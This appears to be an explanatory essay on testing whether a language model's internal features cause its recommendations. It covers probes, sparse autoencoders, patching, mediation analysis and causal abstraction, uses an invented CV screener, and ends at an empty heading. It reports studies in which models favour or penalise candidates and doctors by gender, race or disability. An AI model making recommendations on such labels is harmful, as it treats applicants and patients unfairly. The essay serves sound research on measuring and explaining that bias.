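# Testing whether a model's internal representations drive its recommendations

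## From an internal state to a recommendation: the claims to be tested

A language model is a program that continues text using numerical rules learned from very large amounts of writing. People now ask these models for advice, such as whom to interview, which patient needs urgent care, or which doctor to see. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's output from the numbers the model computes while producing it. Researchers can often find a trace of something like an applicant's gender or a patient's age in those numbers. They then have to test separately whether the trace affects the advice and whether knowing about it helps anyone.

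### Inside a model that screens applicants

In an invented example, a company receives more applications than its recruiters can read, so it gives a language model the job advert and a CV and asks for one word, "interview" or "reject". A recruiter sees this recommendation and usually follows it.

The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The model's activations are all the numbers it computes internally while it processes the CV. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, such as from "captain of the women's football team" to the last position, where the model produces its answer. A feedforward network then works on each position separately. Both parts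 add their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a passive channel through which the parts of the network pass information. GPT-2 small, the early OpenAI model used in *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position.

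At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token that could come next. Only the scores for "interview" and "reject" matter to the company, and D is the first minus the second. When D is positive, the screener favours an interview. D carries more information than the answer alone, because a change inside the model can lower D from 3 to 1 while the answer stays "interview".

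### Representations, features and how researchers find them

A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something. If the activations differ systematically between women's CVs and men's, the screener has a representation of gender, whether or not it uses it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, distinguish this weak sense of the word from two stronger ones: a state can hold relevant information in a format that later processing could use, and later processing can actually use it. Much overclaiming consists of showing the weakest sense and then writing as if the strongest had been established.

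A neuron is a single number in an activation vector. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a model is unlikely to have one that responds only to gender. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed weighted sums of many neurons, and treat the value of the sum on a given CV as the strength of the concept there. A feature is a candidate unit of representation, usually a direction of this kind. This approach assumes that models store concepts as directions and their intensity as distance along them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. It may hold for only some concepts.

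One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. For example, the researcher runs a few thousand CVs of known gender through the screener, records the residual stream at one layer, and fits the weights that best predict gender. Because the researcher chooses the label in advance, a probe can't find properties the researcher didn't think to look for.

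A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a long list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

```
f      = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)
h_new  = W_dec f + b_dec
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b. In a common version, training minimises the squared distance between h and h_new plus a penalty on active entries of f. Each entry of f is a latent with its own direction, a column of W_dec, so the SAE describes the CV's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many. The list f can be much longer than h by design, because a model may store more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once.

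After the SAE is trained, a person or another language model labels a latent by looking at the CVs on which it is most active. If those CVs have women's names, the label might be "female applicant". Training rewarded the SAE for reconstructing activations from a few latents, not for finding latents that the screener relies on or that match an English phrase.

### Two senses of "recommendation"

The screener's "interview" is a recommendation in the ordinary sense, because it advises a person to do something. Researchers who study the screener's internals also make recommendations, about whether to release the model, restrict it to certain jobs, or repair it before release. We call these release recommendations.

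Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. The company developed a method that turns activations into written descriptions, and used it to audit two Claude models before releasing them. The descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic tries to corroborate them with independent methods before fully trusting them.

A release recommendation needs more than a finding. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) distinguish insights about a model from actions, which they define as decisions that people make in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise. By that definition, if the company was already going to withdraw its screener because rejected applicants had complained, discovering a gender feature led to no action.

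A model can also make good recommendations without being ready for release in every setting. The screener's advice on engineers may be excellent, but the right release recommendation may still be to keep it away from nursing applications, because nobody has tried it on them.

### Four claims

Suppose a researcher reports that the screener has a "female applicant" feature, that this feature is why it rejects certain women, and that the company should remove it. The report contains four claims:

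1. **The label claim.** The feature means what its label states. It tracks the applicant's gender, and does not merely track something that tends to go with it.
2. **The use claim.** The screener's recommendation depends on the feature.
3. **The scope claim.** The dependence holds for the CVs, jobs and instructions that the screener will meet at work.
4. **The benefit claim.** Acting on the finding improves a result that people care about.

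Breaking an argument up like this comes from educational testing. Michael Kane's account of validity, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises, divides the step from a test performance to a decision about a candidate into a chain of four inferences: from performance to score, from score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real domain, and from there to the decision. Each inference has its own assumptions, and evidence for one does not support the next. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for SAEs. It may be that a feature predicts the sentiment of a text, that it can be used to push a model's output towards a sentiment, or that it is part of how the model itself judges sentiment, and each of these claims needs a different test.

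### How each claim can fail

A report can mislabel a latent even if its other claims are true. Suppose the latent called "female applicant" actually responds to career breaks. The label could look right because most of the CVs that strongly activate the latent come from women. The recommendation could still depend on the latent across the company's applicants, and removing the latent could still lead to better hires. But a company that believes the label might strip names and pronouns from its CVs, and the latent would still respond to gaps in employment. Testing CVs that separate gender from career breaks would expose the mistake. One such CV could come from a man who took two years off to look after a parent.

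**A readable feature that the model does not use.** Imagine that the residual stream held only two numbers. The number g is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and e measures relevant experience. Now compare two screeners that compute D from them as follows:

- Screener A: D = 2e − 3
- Screener B: D = 2e − g − 3

Suppose a woman and a man both have e = 1.8. Screener A gives each of them D = 0.6 and recommends interviewing both. Screener B gives the woman −0.4 and the man 1.6, and rejects her. A probe for gender scores perfectly on both screeners because both encode g. Changing g from +1 to −1 during the woman's run reveals the difference, since D stays at 0.6 in screener A but rises from −0.4 to 1.6 in screener B. In a real model, the later layers are too complex for researchers to read this dependence off a formula, so they have to intervene and measure the effect. Munigety distinguishes features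 that a network uses from features that it represents but does not read. In philosophy, Harding's "use criterion", which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, likewise requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task in question.

The scope claim does not apply to screener A, because its recommendations do not depend on the gender feature g. The feature could still be useful. If the company never recorded its applicants' gender, it could use a probe on g to sort past applications and compare interview rates. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, that kind of success does not establish what the original model computes. Screener A could also treat women worse without using the gender feature, because e may have been built from things that differ between women and men.

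**The dependence may not hold in other conditions.** The researcher may have tested screener B on one-page CVs for engineering jobs, made from a template in which only the name changes. The company then uses it for nurses, on four-page CVs with a recruiter's notes attached, under an instruction to disregard gender. The feature might have no influence there, or the opposite influence. It might also respond to women's CVs as before but no longer affect D, so checking only the feature's activity would not reveal the change. This is a problem of external validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as whether a causal relationship holds across variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. The practical rule in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) is to permit reliance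 on a system only within the scope that the evidence supports. For the screener, that means engineers, short CVs and the original instruction, until someone tests other conditions.

**A correct finding may not lead to a useful fix.** Suppose g does represent gender, screener B uses it on every kind of CV the company receives, and the company fixes g at zero for everyone. Women's interview rate may still barely move, because e counts uninterrupted years of employment and the women in this pool have more interruptions. Fixing g at zero could even harm women, since some models might use gender to avoid penalizing a gap that looks like maternity leave, and without the feature they would treat the gap as idleness.

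More basically, evidence that a feature drives a decision does not show that the decision is good. A researcher may correctly label a feature as representing uninterrupted years of work and show that the screener depends on it for every applicant, even though uninterrupted years do not predict how well people do the job. Even sound advice may bring no benefit, because the recruiter may ignore it or follow it on the wrong occasions.

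### Which test bears on which claim

The tests differ in what the tester touches: the text that goes in, the activations, or the decision that people make afterwards.

| Test | What the tester does with the screener | Claim it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Changes "Maria" to "Mark" on a CV and compares D | Scope, when run on realistic CVs; it also establishes that there is an effect to explain | Which internal feature carried the effect |
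| Probe or label check | Sees whether the feature tracks gender on new CVs, including misleading ones | Label | Whether later layers use the feature |
| Steering | Pushes the activations along the feature's direction and watches D | Use | Whether the screener takes the same route on an unedited CV |
| Ablation | Removes the feature's contribution, or sets it to a neutral value | Use | Whether other parts of the network stepped in to replace it |
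| Patching | Copies the feature's value from Mark's run into Maria's | Use, with a value that occurs naturally | Whether the result extends to other CVs |
| Repeated edits | Runs the same edits on other jobs, CV formats and instructions | Scope | Whether the effect is good or bad for anyone |
| Outcome test | Compares hiring results with and without the action | Benefit | Why the action worked |

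Baker and colleagues note that if behaviour changes when an aspect of the input changes, this is some evidence that the system uses a representation of that aspect. But a behavioural test like this doesn't identify the representation. Changing "Maria" to "Mark" could affect the recommendation through latent 4,112, through a dozen other latents, or through some association with the name that has nothing to do with gender.

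Steering, ablation and patching give the most direct evidence on whether the screener uses a feature, but inferring "the screener relies on this feature" from "this edit moved D" requires causal assumptions that the edit alone does not test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore limit the claim an intervention supports to the edit's average effect on a chosen measure over a set of inputs.

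The number of claims someone has to defend depends on what they want to do. To sort old applications by gender, the company needs the label claim and a probe that works on its own CVs. To tell a regulator why the screener turned down a group of women last spring, it also needs the use claim to hold for those applications. If it wants to remove the feature and announce that hiring is now fairer, it has to compare hiring before and after the change, and a procedure for judging the whole chain has to account for other reasons hiring might have improved.

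## What a causal claim about a feature requires

A researcher who writes that the "female applicant" feature "drives" the screener's rejections is making the use claim, but may have evidence only for something weaker. There are four things the researcher could have established:

1. **Association.** The feature's value goes with the recommendation: CVs that activate it more tend to get a lower D.
2. **Control.** Editing the feature changes the recommendation. The edit can be of any size, including values that no real CV produces.
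3. **Sufficiency.** Giving the feature the value it has when the behaviour occurs naturally reproduces some or all of the behaviour.
4. **Use.** The model's own computation depends on the feature, so the behaviour weakens when researchers remove the feature or hold it still.

The list runs roughly from the easiest claim to the hardest, but passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the next. Screener A, for example, computes D = 2e − 3 and ignores the gender value g. If experience e averages 1.4 among the women who apply and 1.8 among the men, D averages −0.2 for women and 0.6 for men. The gender feature then predicts recommendations quite well, but editing it doesn't change them. Control can also occur without sufficiency. Suppose D changes only when someone raises a feature to ten times its usual value. That feature can control D, but it can't explain why Maria and Mark got different answers,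 because neither CV brings it near that value.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about model internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The lowest level is observation (is A associated with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is counterfactuals (would changing A have changed B in this particular case?). Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the level above.

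The running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If some activations in a layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that this edit changes refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't establish that the researcher has found "the refusal mechanism", and the effect may vanish on new kinds of prompt. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered.

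Association belongs on the observational rung. Control and sufficiency belong on the interventional rung, as claims about averages over a set of CVs. The use claim can be interventional, as in "Removing this feature raises women's interview rate by five points on these 2,000 CVs", or counterfactual, as in "Maria would have got an interview but for this feature". Maria or her lawyer would want the counterfactual version.

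Researchers often fail to distinguish these levels. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper describes a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

A claim about a single prompt is hard to check because it requires a structural model, an account of which internal variables respond to which others. Joshi and colleagues use a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering has three steps: infer the background factors that produced the observed run, change the one variable, and run the computation forward with those factors fixed.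 Patching carries out the second step but does not supply the structural model that the other two need.

Because a network is a program, anyone can rerun Maria's CV with one internal number changed and read off D. This shows what the program outputs with that number changed, but Maria wants to know what the screener would have recommended if it had taken her for a man. The answer depends on what else would have changed inside the screener. For example, it might have read the two-year gap in her employment differently. The rerun changes only the edited number and the values that depend on it, and the result doesn't show whether other values should have changed too.

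Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that counterfactual claims about a single prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In practice, this means data in which someone has varied the relevant concepts separately and knows which one changed. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis can separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature. For the screener, CVs in which gender and career breaks vary separately would provide such data.

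### How much of an effect passes through a feature

Average effects are easier to study, and researchers can sometimes use mediation analysis to divide an average effect into the part that passes through a feature and the part that does not. In a hypothetical experiment, the screener recommends interviews for 50% of a set of CVs with women's names. When the researchers replace the names with men's, the rate rises to 60%. They then rerun the renamed CVs with the gender feature frozen at the value it had under the original name, and the rate rises to only 54%.

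```
total effect of the name        60 − 50 = 10 points
effect with feature frozen      54 − 50 =  4 points
effect through the feature      10 −  4 =  6 points
```

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this kind of analysis to gender bias in language models. It defines the natural direct effect as the change in output when the input changes but the mediator (here the feature) keeps its old value. The natural indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have under the changed input. These effects are proportional changes, so on the screener's overall rates the direct effect is 54/50 − 1, or 8%, and the total effect is 60/50 − 1, or 20%.

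Measuring the indirect effect takes a separate experiment, which keeps the woman's name and installs the feature value from the renamed CV. If the recommendation rate is then 56%, the indirect effect is 6 points, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. The two effects don't always add up this way. If the rate is 53%, the feature alone adds 3 points, the rest of the name's influence alone adds 4, and the last 3 appear only when both change together. Six of the ten points would still disappear when the feature is held fixed, but the feature would produce only 3 by itself.

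Networks are convenient subjects for mediation analysis because a researcher can change the input and use patching to hold an internal component at the value it would have had without the change. Nobody can do the equivalent with a patient, which would mean giving a drug while holding blood pressure at exactly what it would have been without the drug. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that mediation analysis uses patching to compute both direct and indirect effects.

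The six points still rest on assumptions:

- **The renaming changes only gender.** If the men's names also sound younger or richer, the ten points mix several effects.
- **The frozen feature holds all of the screener's information about gender.** A second copy elsewhere would go on responding to the new name, and its effect would end up among the four "direct" points.
- **Freezing disturbs nothing else.** The frozen run combines a man's name with a woman's feature value. The screener may never have met that combination, and it could set off a pathway that is normally quiet.
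- **The feature's effect doesn't depend on the other pathways.** Otherwise the six points have no unique reading, as in the 53% case.
- **The interview rate is the right measure.** It misses any change in D that doesn't flip an answer.
- **The differences are larger than the noise.** With 400 separate CVs in each condition, a gap of four points has a standard error of about 3.5. Using the same CVs throughout helps.

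### Installing a feature and removing it

In screener B, where D = 2e − g − 3, changing g from +1 to −1 adds 2 to D whatever the value of e. Because D is a simple sum, installing the feature and removing it lead to the same conclusion, and one test is enough. In a network whose parts interact, the two tests can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose the screener has one component that detects women's names and another that detects career breaks, and each is either on or off. In one version of the screener, either component alone triggers a rejection. In another, the screener rejects only when both are on.

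| Test on the name component | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Install it on a CV where both are off | Full effect: the CV is now a reject | No effect |
| Remove it from a CV where both are on | No effect: the career-break component still triggers the rejection | Full effect: the CV now gets an interview |

A researcher who only installs components would call the name component decisive in the first version of the screener and irrelevant in the second. One who only removes components would conclude the reverse. Both could run their experiments correctly and still disagree, because sufficiency and use are different properties and each needs its own test. Researchers can measure the strength of both by copying natural feature values between inputs. Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction for patching, which they say identifies a sufficient way to control a behaviour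 but leaves open whether other pathways would work equally well. They endorse the advice of the interpretability researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda to test in both directions.

Even a researcher who runs both tests has to interpret the result carefully when removing a component has no effect. If the name component and the career-break component can each cause a rejection alone, removing only the name component won't change the outcome for a CV that activates both. Removing both at once would reveal their effect, but the researcher would have to know which two to remove, and an SAE with 10,000 latents has nearly 50 million pairs.

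### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

A researcher can test a complete hypothesis about how the network reaches its answer, rather than testing features one at a time. The hypothesis is a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. The researcher swaps values inside the algorithm, makes the corresponding swaps inside the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. The theory behind this approach is called causal abstraction.

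A tutorial by the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result as S1, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm has S1 = 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it has S1 = 9 and outputs 15. Putting the second S1 into the first run gives 9 + 5 = 14. To test whether a particular hidden neuron stores S1, a researcher copies that neuron's value from the network's run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 3, 5. If the network also outputs 14, that is some evidence for the hypothesis. The share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's is called its interchange intervention accuracy. A network can add every ordinary input correctly and still score low on this measure, because it computes the sum in a different way.

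Large networks seldom store a variable in one neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activation vector in new coordinates. They swap a coordinate and convert the vector back. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains the map until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The original method allowed only maps that preserve lengths and angles, such as rotations.

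*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without that restriction, when the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof needs five assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, as texts are; no layer loses information about the input; every layer has some state that leads to each possible output; the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order; and the network does solve the task. Roughly, if a hidden state retains the whole input, a complex enough map can compute whatever the algorithm needs and then pick a state that gives the required output. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, which is wrongly attributed to the network.

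Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this also happens in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Flexible maps matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored near-perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely. The match for flexible maps broke down, however, when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data.

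Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and connect it to an old worry in philosophy, raised by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that on a loose definition of "implements" almost any physical system implements any computation. They answer that a match between algorithm and network gives real control over the network, so it deserves to count as implementation in a minimal sense, but that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs. For example, if a child sorts pairs of shapes and faces by asking "same or different?", the explanation should carry over to pairs of arrows. This seems right, but it is a large concession, because it means that a high score on the kind of input that trained the map is no longer strong evidence by itself. The flexible maps for the name task failed the test that Geiger and colleagues propose.

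Another response is to keep the maps simple and check that they can fail. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a single-author blog post, did this for a rotation-only search on BERT, an older Google language model, with a task about negation and word meaning. It reports a best accuracy of 0.95 on the trained model, at most 0.39 on a model with random weights, and about 0.50 (chance) when the target was a scrambled or meaningless algorithm. So the rotations did not fit every model and algorithm. The wrong algorithms were obviously wrong, though, and the author says a harder test would use plausible ones.

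In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses a "carry the one" variable when it adds two-digit numbers. To find the variable, they used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which allows slightly more than a rotation alone. If the hypothesis is right, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 81, and such swaps worked well. But deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random dimensions did about as little harm. The subspace was sufficient for controlling the answer but apparently unnecessary for computing it. Sutter and colleagues caution that models can compensate for deleted parts, so the small drop is strong evidence rather than proof.

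They explain the result by a false join. One direction separates inputs that need a carry from those that don't. Another, unrelated direction pushes answers up or down by ten. The map connects the two, and the pair then behaves like a single causal feature. The same trick works on screener A, which ignores gender. Define a new coordinate v = e + g/2. Then

```
D = 2e − 3 = 2(v − g/2) − 3 = 2v − g − 3
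```

This is screener B's formula with v in place of e. For a woman with e = 1.8, v is 2.3 and D is 0.6. Changing g to −1 while holding v fixed raises D to 2.6, so being a woman seems to lower D by two points. Changing g while holding e fixed leaves D at 0.6. Both calculations are correct. The gender effect appears because the researcher held v fixed, and only evidence that the screener computes e rather than v can show that this was a bad choice.

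### Stating the assumptions

Each of these failures involves a condition that somebody relied on without writing it down. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to write such conditions down. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a result supports a particular causal claim. Economists routinely state theirs, and Lin and Liu list the ones that common interpretability methods need:

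| Method | What researchers usually report | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The chosen components cover all the causal pathways; the patch wakes no dormant or parallel pathway; the output measure reflects the behaviour in question |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activating a latent changes behaviour | The latents are the model's own units, not one of many possible decompositions; they don't split into smaller units; each stands for one concept; together they cover everything causally relevant |
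| Causal abstraction | Swaps come out as the algorithm predicts | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention; the search found a real match, not a statistical artefact |
| Probing with ablation | Ablation changes behaviour | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept |

Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." Validation, shown in the middle column of the table, is what happened when someone intervened. Identification is the reason that result points to this mechanism rather than another. The carry-one subspace had excellent validation. Lin and Liu also cite a case in which researchers trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's latents were missing from the smaller one. This counts against the assumption that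 latents are the model's own units.

Lin and Liu also audited ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods, and found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Six papers discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a validation score as causal support, three did so in part, and the two that distinguished validation from causal support were both critiques of existing methods. Two coders then rated 30 more papers and again found no dedicated section.

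The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders worked from abstracts and metadata such as title and venue, and an abstract would rarely mention an assumptions section in the body of the paper. The coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers counted as substituting validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. They argue that the low agreement supports their conclusion, since clear disclosures would be easy to code, but vague coding rules could equally explain it. The ten-paper audit, which drew on the main texts, is better evidence that the practice is missing, though a single coder did it and the sample can't show how common the problem is.

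The case for disclosure doesn't depend much on those counts, because a causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs. Lin and Liu ask for five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
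5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

The norm covers only papers that use causal language, so researchers who care more about practical results than causal identification can describe their results without causal language. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests.

For the invented mediation result, a useful disclosure would state that the six points assume the screener has no second copy of gender outside the frozen feature. It would report a search for one, perhaps by training a new probe for gender on the later layers while the feature is frozen. It would also state that, if the other pathways work independently, a missed copy means gender information accounts for more than six of the ten points.

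## Behavioural tests: changing the input and measuring the recommendation

Behavioural tests measure effects like the ten-point effect of changing the names on a set of CVs in the mediation example. They need no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can send the screener a CV can run one. Researchers learn from the result how large an effect an internal feature has to account for.

### The paired-input design

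1. **Hold a case fixed.** Take one CV, one job advert and one set of instructions.
2. **Change one attribute.** Copy the CV and turn "Maria" into "Mark", along with any pronouns that would contradict the new name.
3. **Sample repeatedly.** Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Above zero, the same CV can get "interview" once and "reject" the next time, so each version needs several runs. At zero the model takes the highest-scoring token, and one run per version will do.
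4. **Compare recommendation rates.** Do this over many CVs, always within pairs.
5. **Give an interval.** A gap means little until the reader knows how much of it chance could produce.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this design on fourteen models at temperature zero. They took 6,006 real US job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Their counts for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, are enough to work out the gap and its interval:

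```
White name yes, Black name no      953 pairs
Black name yes, White name no      443 pairs
gap              (953 − 443) / 24,024                     = 2.123 points
standard error   √(953 + 443 − 510²/24,024) / 24,024      = 0.155 points
95% interval     2.123 ± 1.96 × 0.155                     = 1.82 to 2.43 points
```

Gao and colleagues got the same interval by resampling whole postings, which allows for similarities among the four pairs from one posting. The estimate is precise because the CVs are paired. With two unrelated sets of 24,024 CVs and an interview rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 0.46 points, three times as large as with pairing.

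The gap is a net figure. Changing the name changed the decision in 1,396 pairs, and in 443 of those the Black applicant got the interview. Two White names might also get different decisions, so a careful tester adds pairs with names from the same group as a baseline.

The result also applies only to the model version tested. Every model in the panel from 2024 or later had either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. A company that upgrades the model behind its screener therefore has to test the screener again.

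### Hiring in 177 occupations

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, measured how much weight models give demographic labels relative to qualifications, and whether alignment training changes this. Alignment training is a later stage that teaches a model that continues text to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. They tested 20 models with alignment training and 9 without it, on 177 occupations covering nearly half of US employment.

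For each occupation they generated 100 candidate profiles and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not. A block near the top of the CV stated these attributes outright. Each model then read two CVs and picked one, 70,800 times. The two CVs always came from different profiles, so they differed in qualifications as well as demographics. This departs from the strict paired design, and a regression has to separate the influences:

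```
log [ P(choose i) / P(choose j) ]  =  β_female Δfemale + β_Black ΔBlack + β_disabled Δdisabled
                                      + weighted differences in qualifications
                                      + λ Δposition
```

Each Δ is candidate i's value minus candidate j's. Among the aligned models, β was +0.119 for female candidates, +0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. Between equally qualified candidates, these coefficients give a woman about a 53% chance of being chosen over a man, a Black candidate about a 52% chance over a White one, and a disabled candidate about a 48% chance over a non-disabled one. Two more flexible statistical models gave the same signs, though one put the female advantage at only 0.076. By contrast, human employers in the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive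 responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

To isolate alignment training, they compared ten matched pairs of models, each with the same architecture before and after it. They report that the training amplified the female advantage by 396%, the Black advantage by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. It also raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Dividing each demographic weight by the weight on one year of education therefore gives a different picture:

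| Attribute | Weight before | Weight after | Before, in years of education | After, in years of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Before alignment training, the models barely responded to anything in the CVs, and the regression explained almost none of their choices. A model that starts to use the information in CVs will put more weight on all of it. So "amplifies" is accurate for outcomes, because demographic labels now change more decisions. It is much less clear that the training strengthened demographic preferences relative to merit, and for disability, the penalty shrank relative to every qualification measured.

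Wang and colleagues also looked inside some of the models. They began with two candidates labelled male, White and non-disabled, changed one label on the first candidate, and recorded the hidden state h at the last token of both prompts. At each layer they computed

```
contrastive decision effect = (h_changed − h_original) · (u_1 − u_2)
```

where u_1 and u_2 are the vectors that the model uses to score the answers "1" and "2". A positive value means that the new label moved the state towards choosing the first candidate. In Olmo-3-32B, an open model, alignment training shifted this quantity at the final layer by +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability.

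The paper measured this quantity while changing only the prompt, and never edited an activation to see whether the choice changed. At the final layer, the quantity is close to the change in the output score, so it largely restates the behavioural result. In earlier layers, it shows that the label moved the state along the answer direction, but later layers could cancel that movement. Later layers could also turn information stored in another direction into a decision, and the measure would miss that information until they did. The paper attributes the disadvantage of disabled candidates partly to "models' internal representations". This implies that the model uses those representations to make its recommendation, but the evidence supports only an association between an internal shift and a behavioural one. Testing whether the model uses them would mean copying the changed state into the original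 run, or removing it from the changed run.

### Recommending a doctor

Testing one attribute at a time is slow when a recommendation depends on many. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) varied them all at once. Each prompt described a patient and five invented family doctors, and the model had to choose one of the doctors. The researchers randomised each doctor's rating, fee, number of reviews and other details independently, and used the doctor's name to signal gender and ethnicity. Because no other detail varies systematically with the gender of the name, the average difference in choice rates between women's and men's names estimates the effect of that gender signal. Six small open models and GPT-4o-mini gave 40,068 scored responses in total.

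With five doctors, each has a 20% baseline chance of being recommended. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased that chance by 31.4 percentage points (95% interval 30.5 to 32.3), and raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered it by 20.0 points. A female name added 2.5 points (1.8 to 3.2), about as much as a $12.50 discount at 20 points per $100. Compared with White names, Hispanic names added 2.8 points, South Asian names 2.9 and Black names 1.3, while East Asian names made no detectable difference. Being listed fifth instead of first lowered a doctor's chance by 6.2 points, a larger effect than any of those for gender or ethnicity.

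Gillani and Baig also checked their analysis on simulated choices, which they generated from a formula with planted effects of +0.10 for female names and −0.15 for Black names on the log-odds scale, and ethnicity effects of zero. The analysis recovered the signs and sizes of the planted effects and found no ethnicity effects. This check guards against mistakes such as a reversed sign, which would be natural to suspect because the result on real data runs opposite to most studies of human discrimination.

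The simulation could not show that real names signal only gender and ethnicity, so a separate check compared names within the same gender and ethnic group. Choice rates differed between these names by far more than chance would explain. The models were apparently responding to something else about particular names, perhaps how familiar they were, so the group figures are less precise than their intervals suggest.

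Random variation between runs affected some models more than others. When the researchers repeated a prompt five times, the most common choice accounted for 99% of answers from Gemma 3 4B but 73% from Mistral 7B. They also ran an exploratory pilot on four Claude models, with 50 choice sets each. As in the main study, all four chose women more often than men. They also chose East Asian names far more often than White ones, which the models in the main study did not.

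### Telling a model to ignore an attribute

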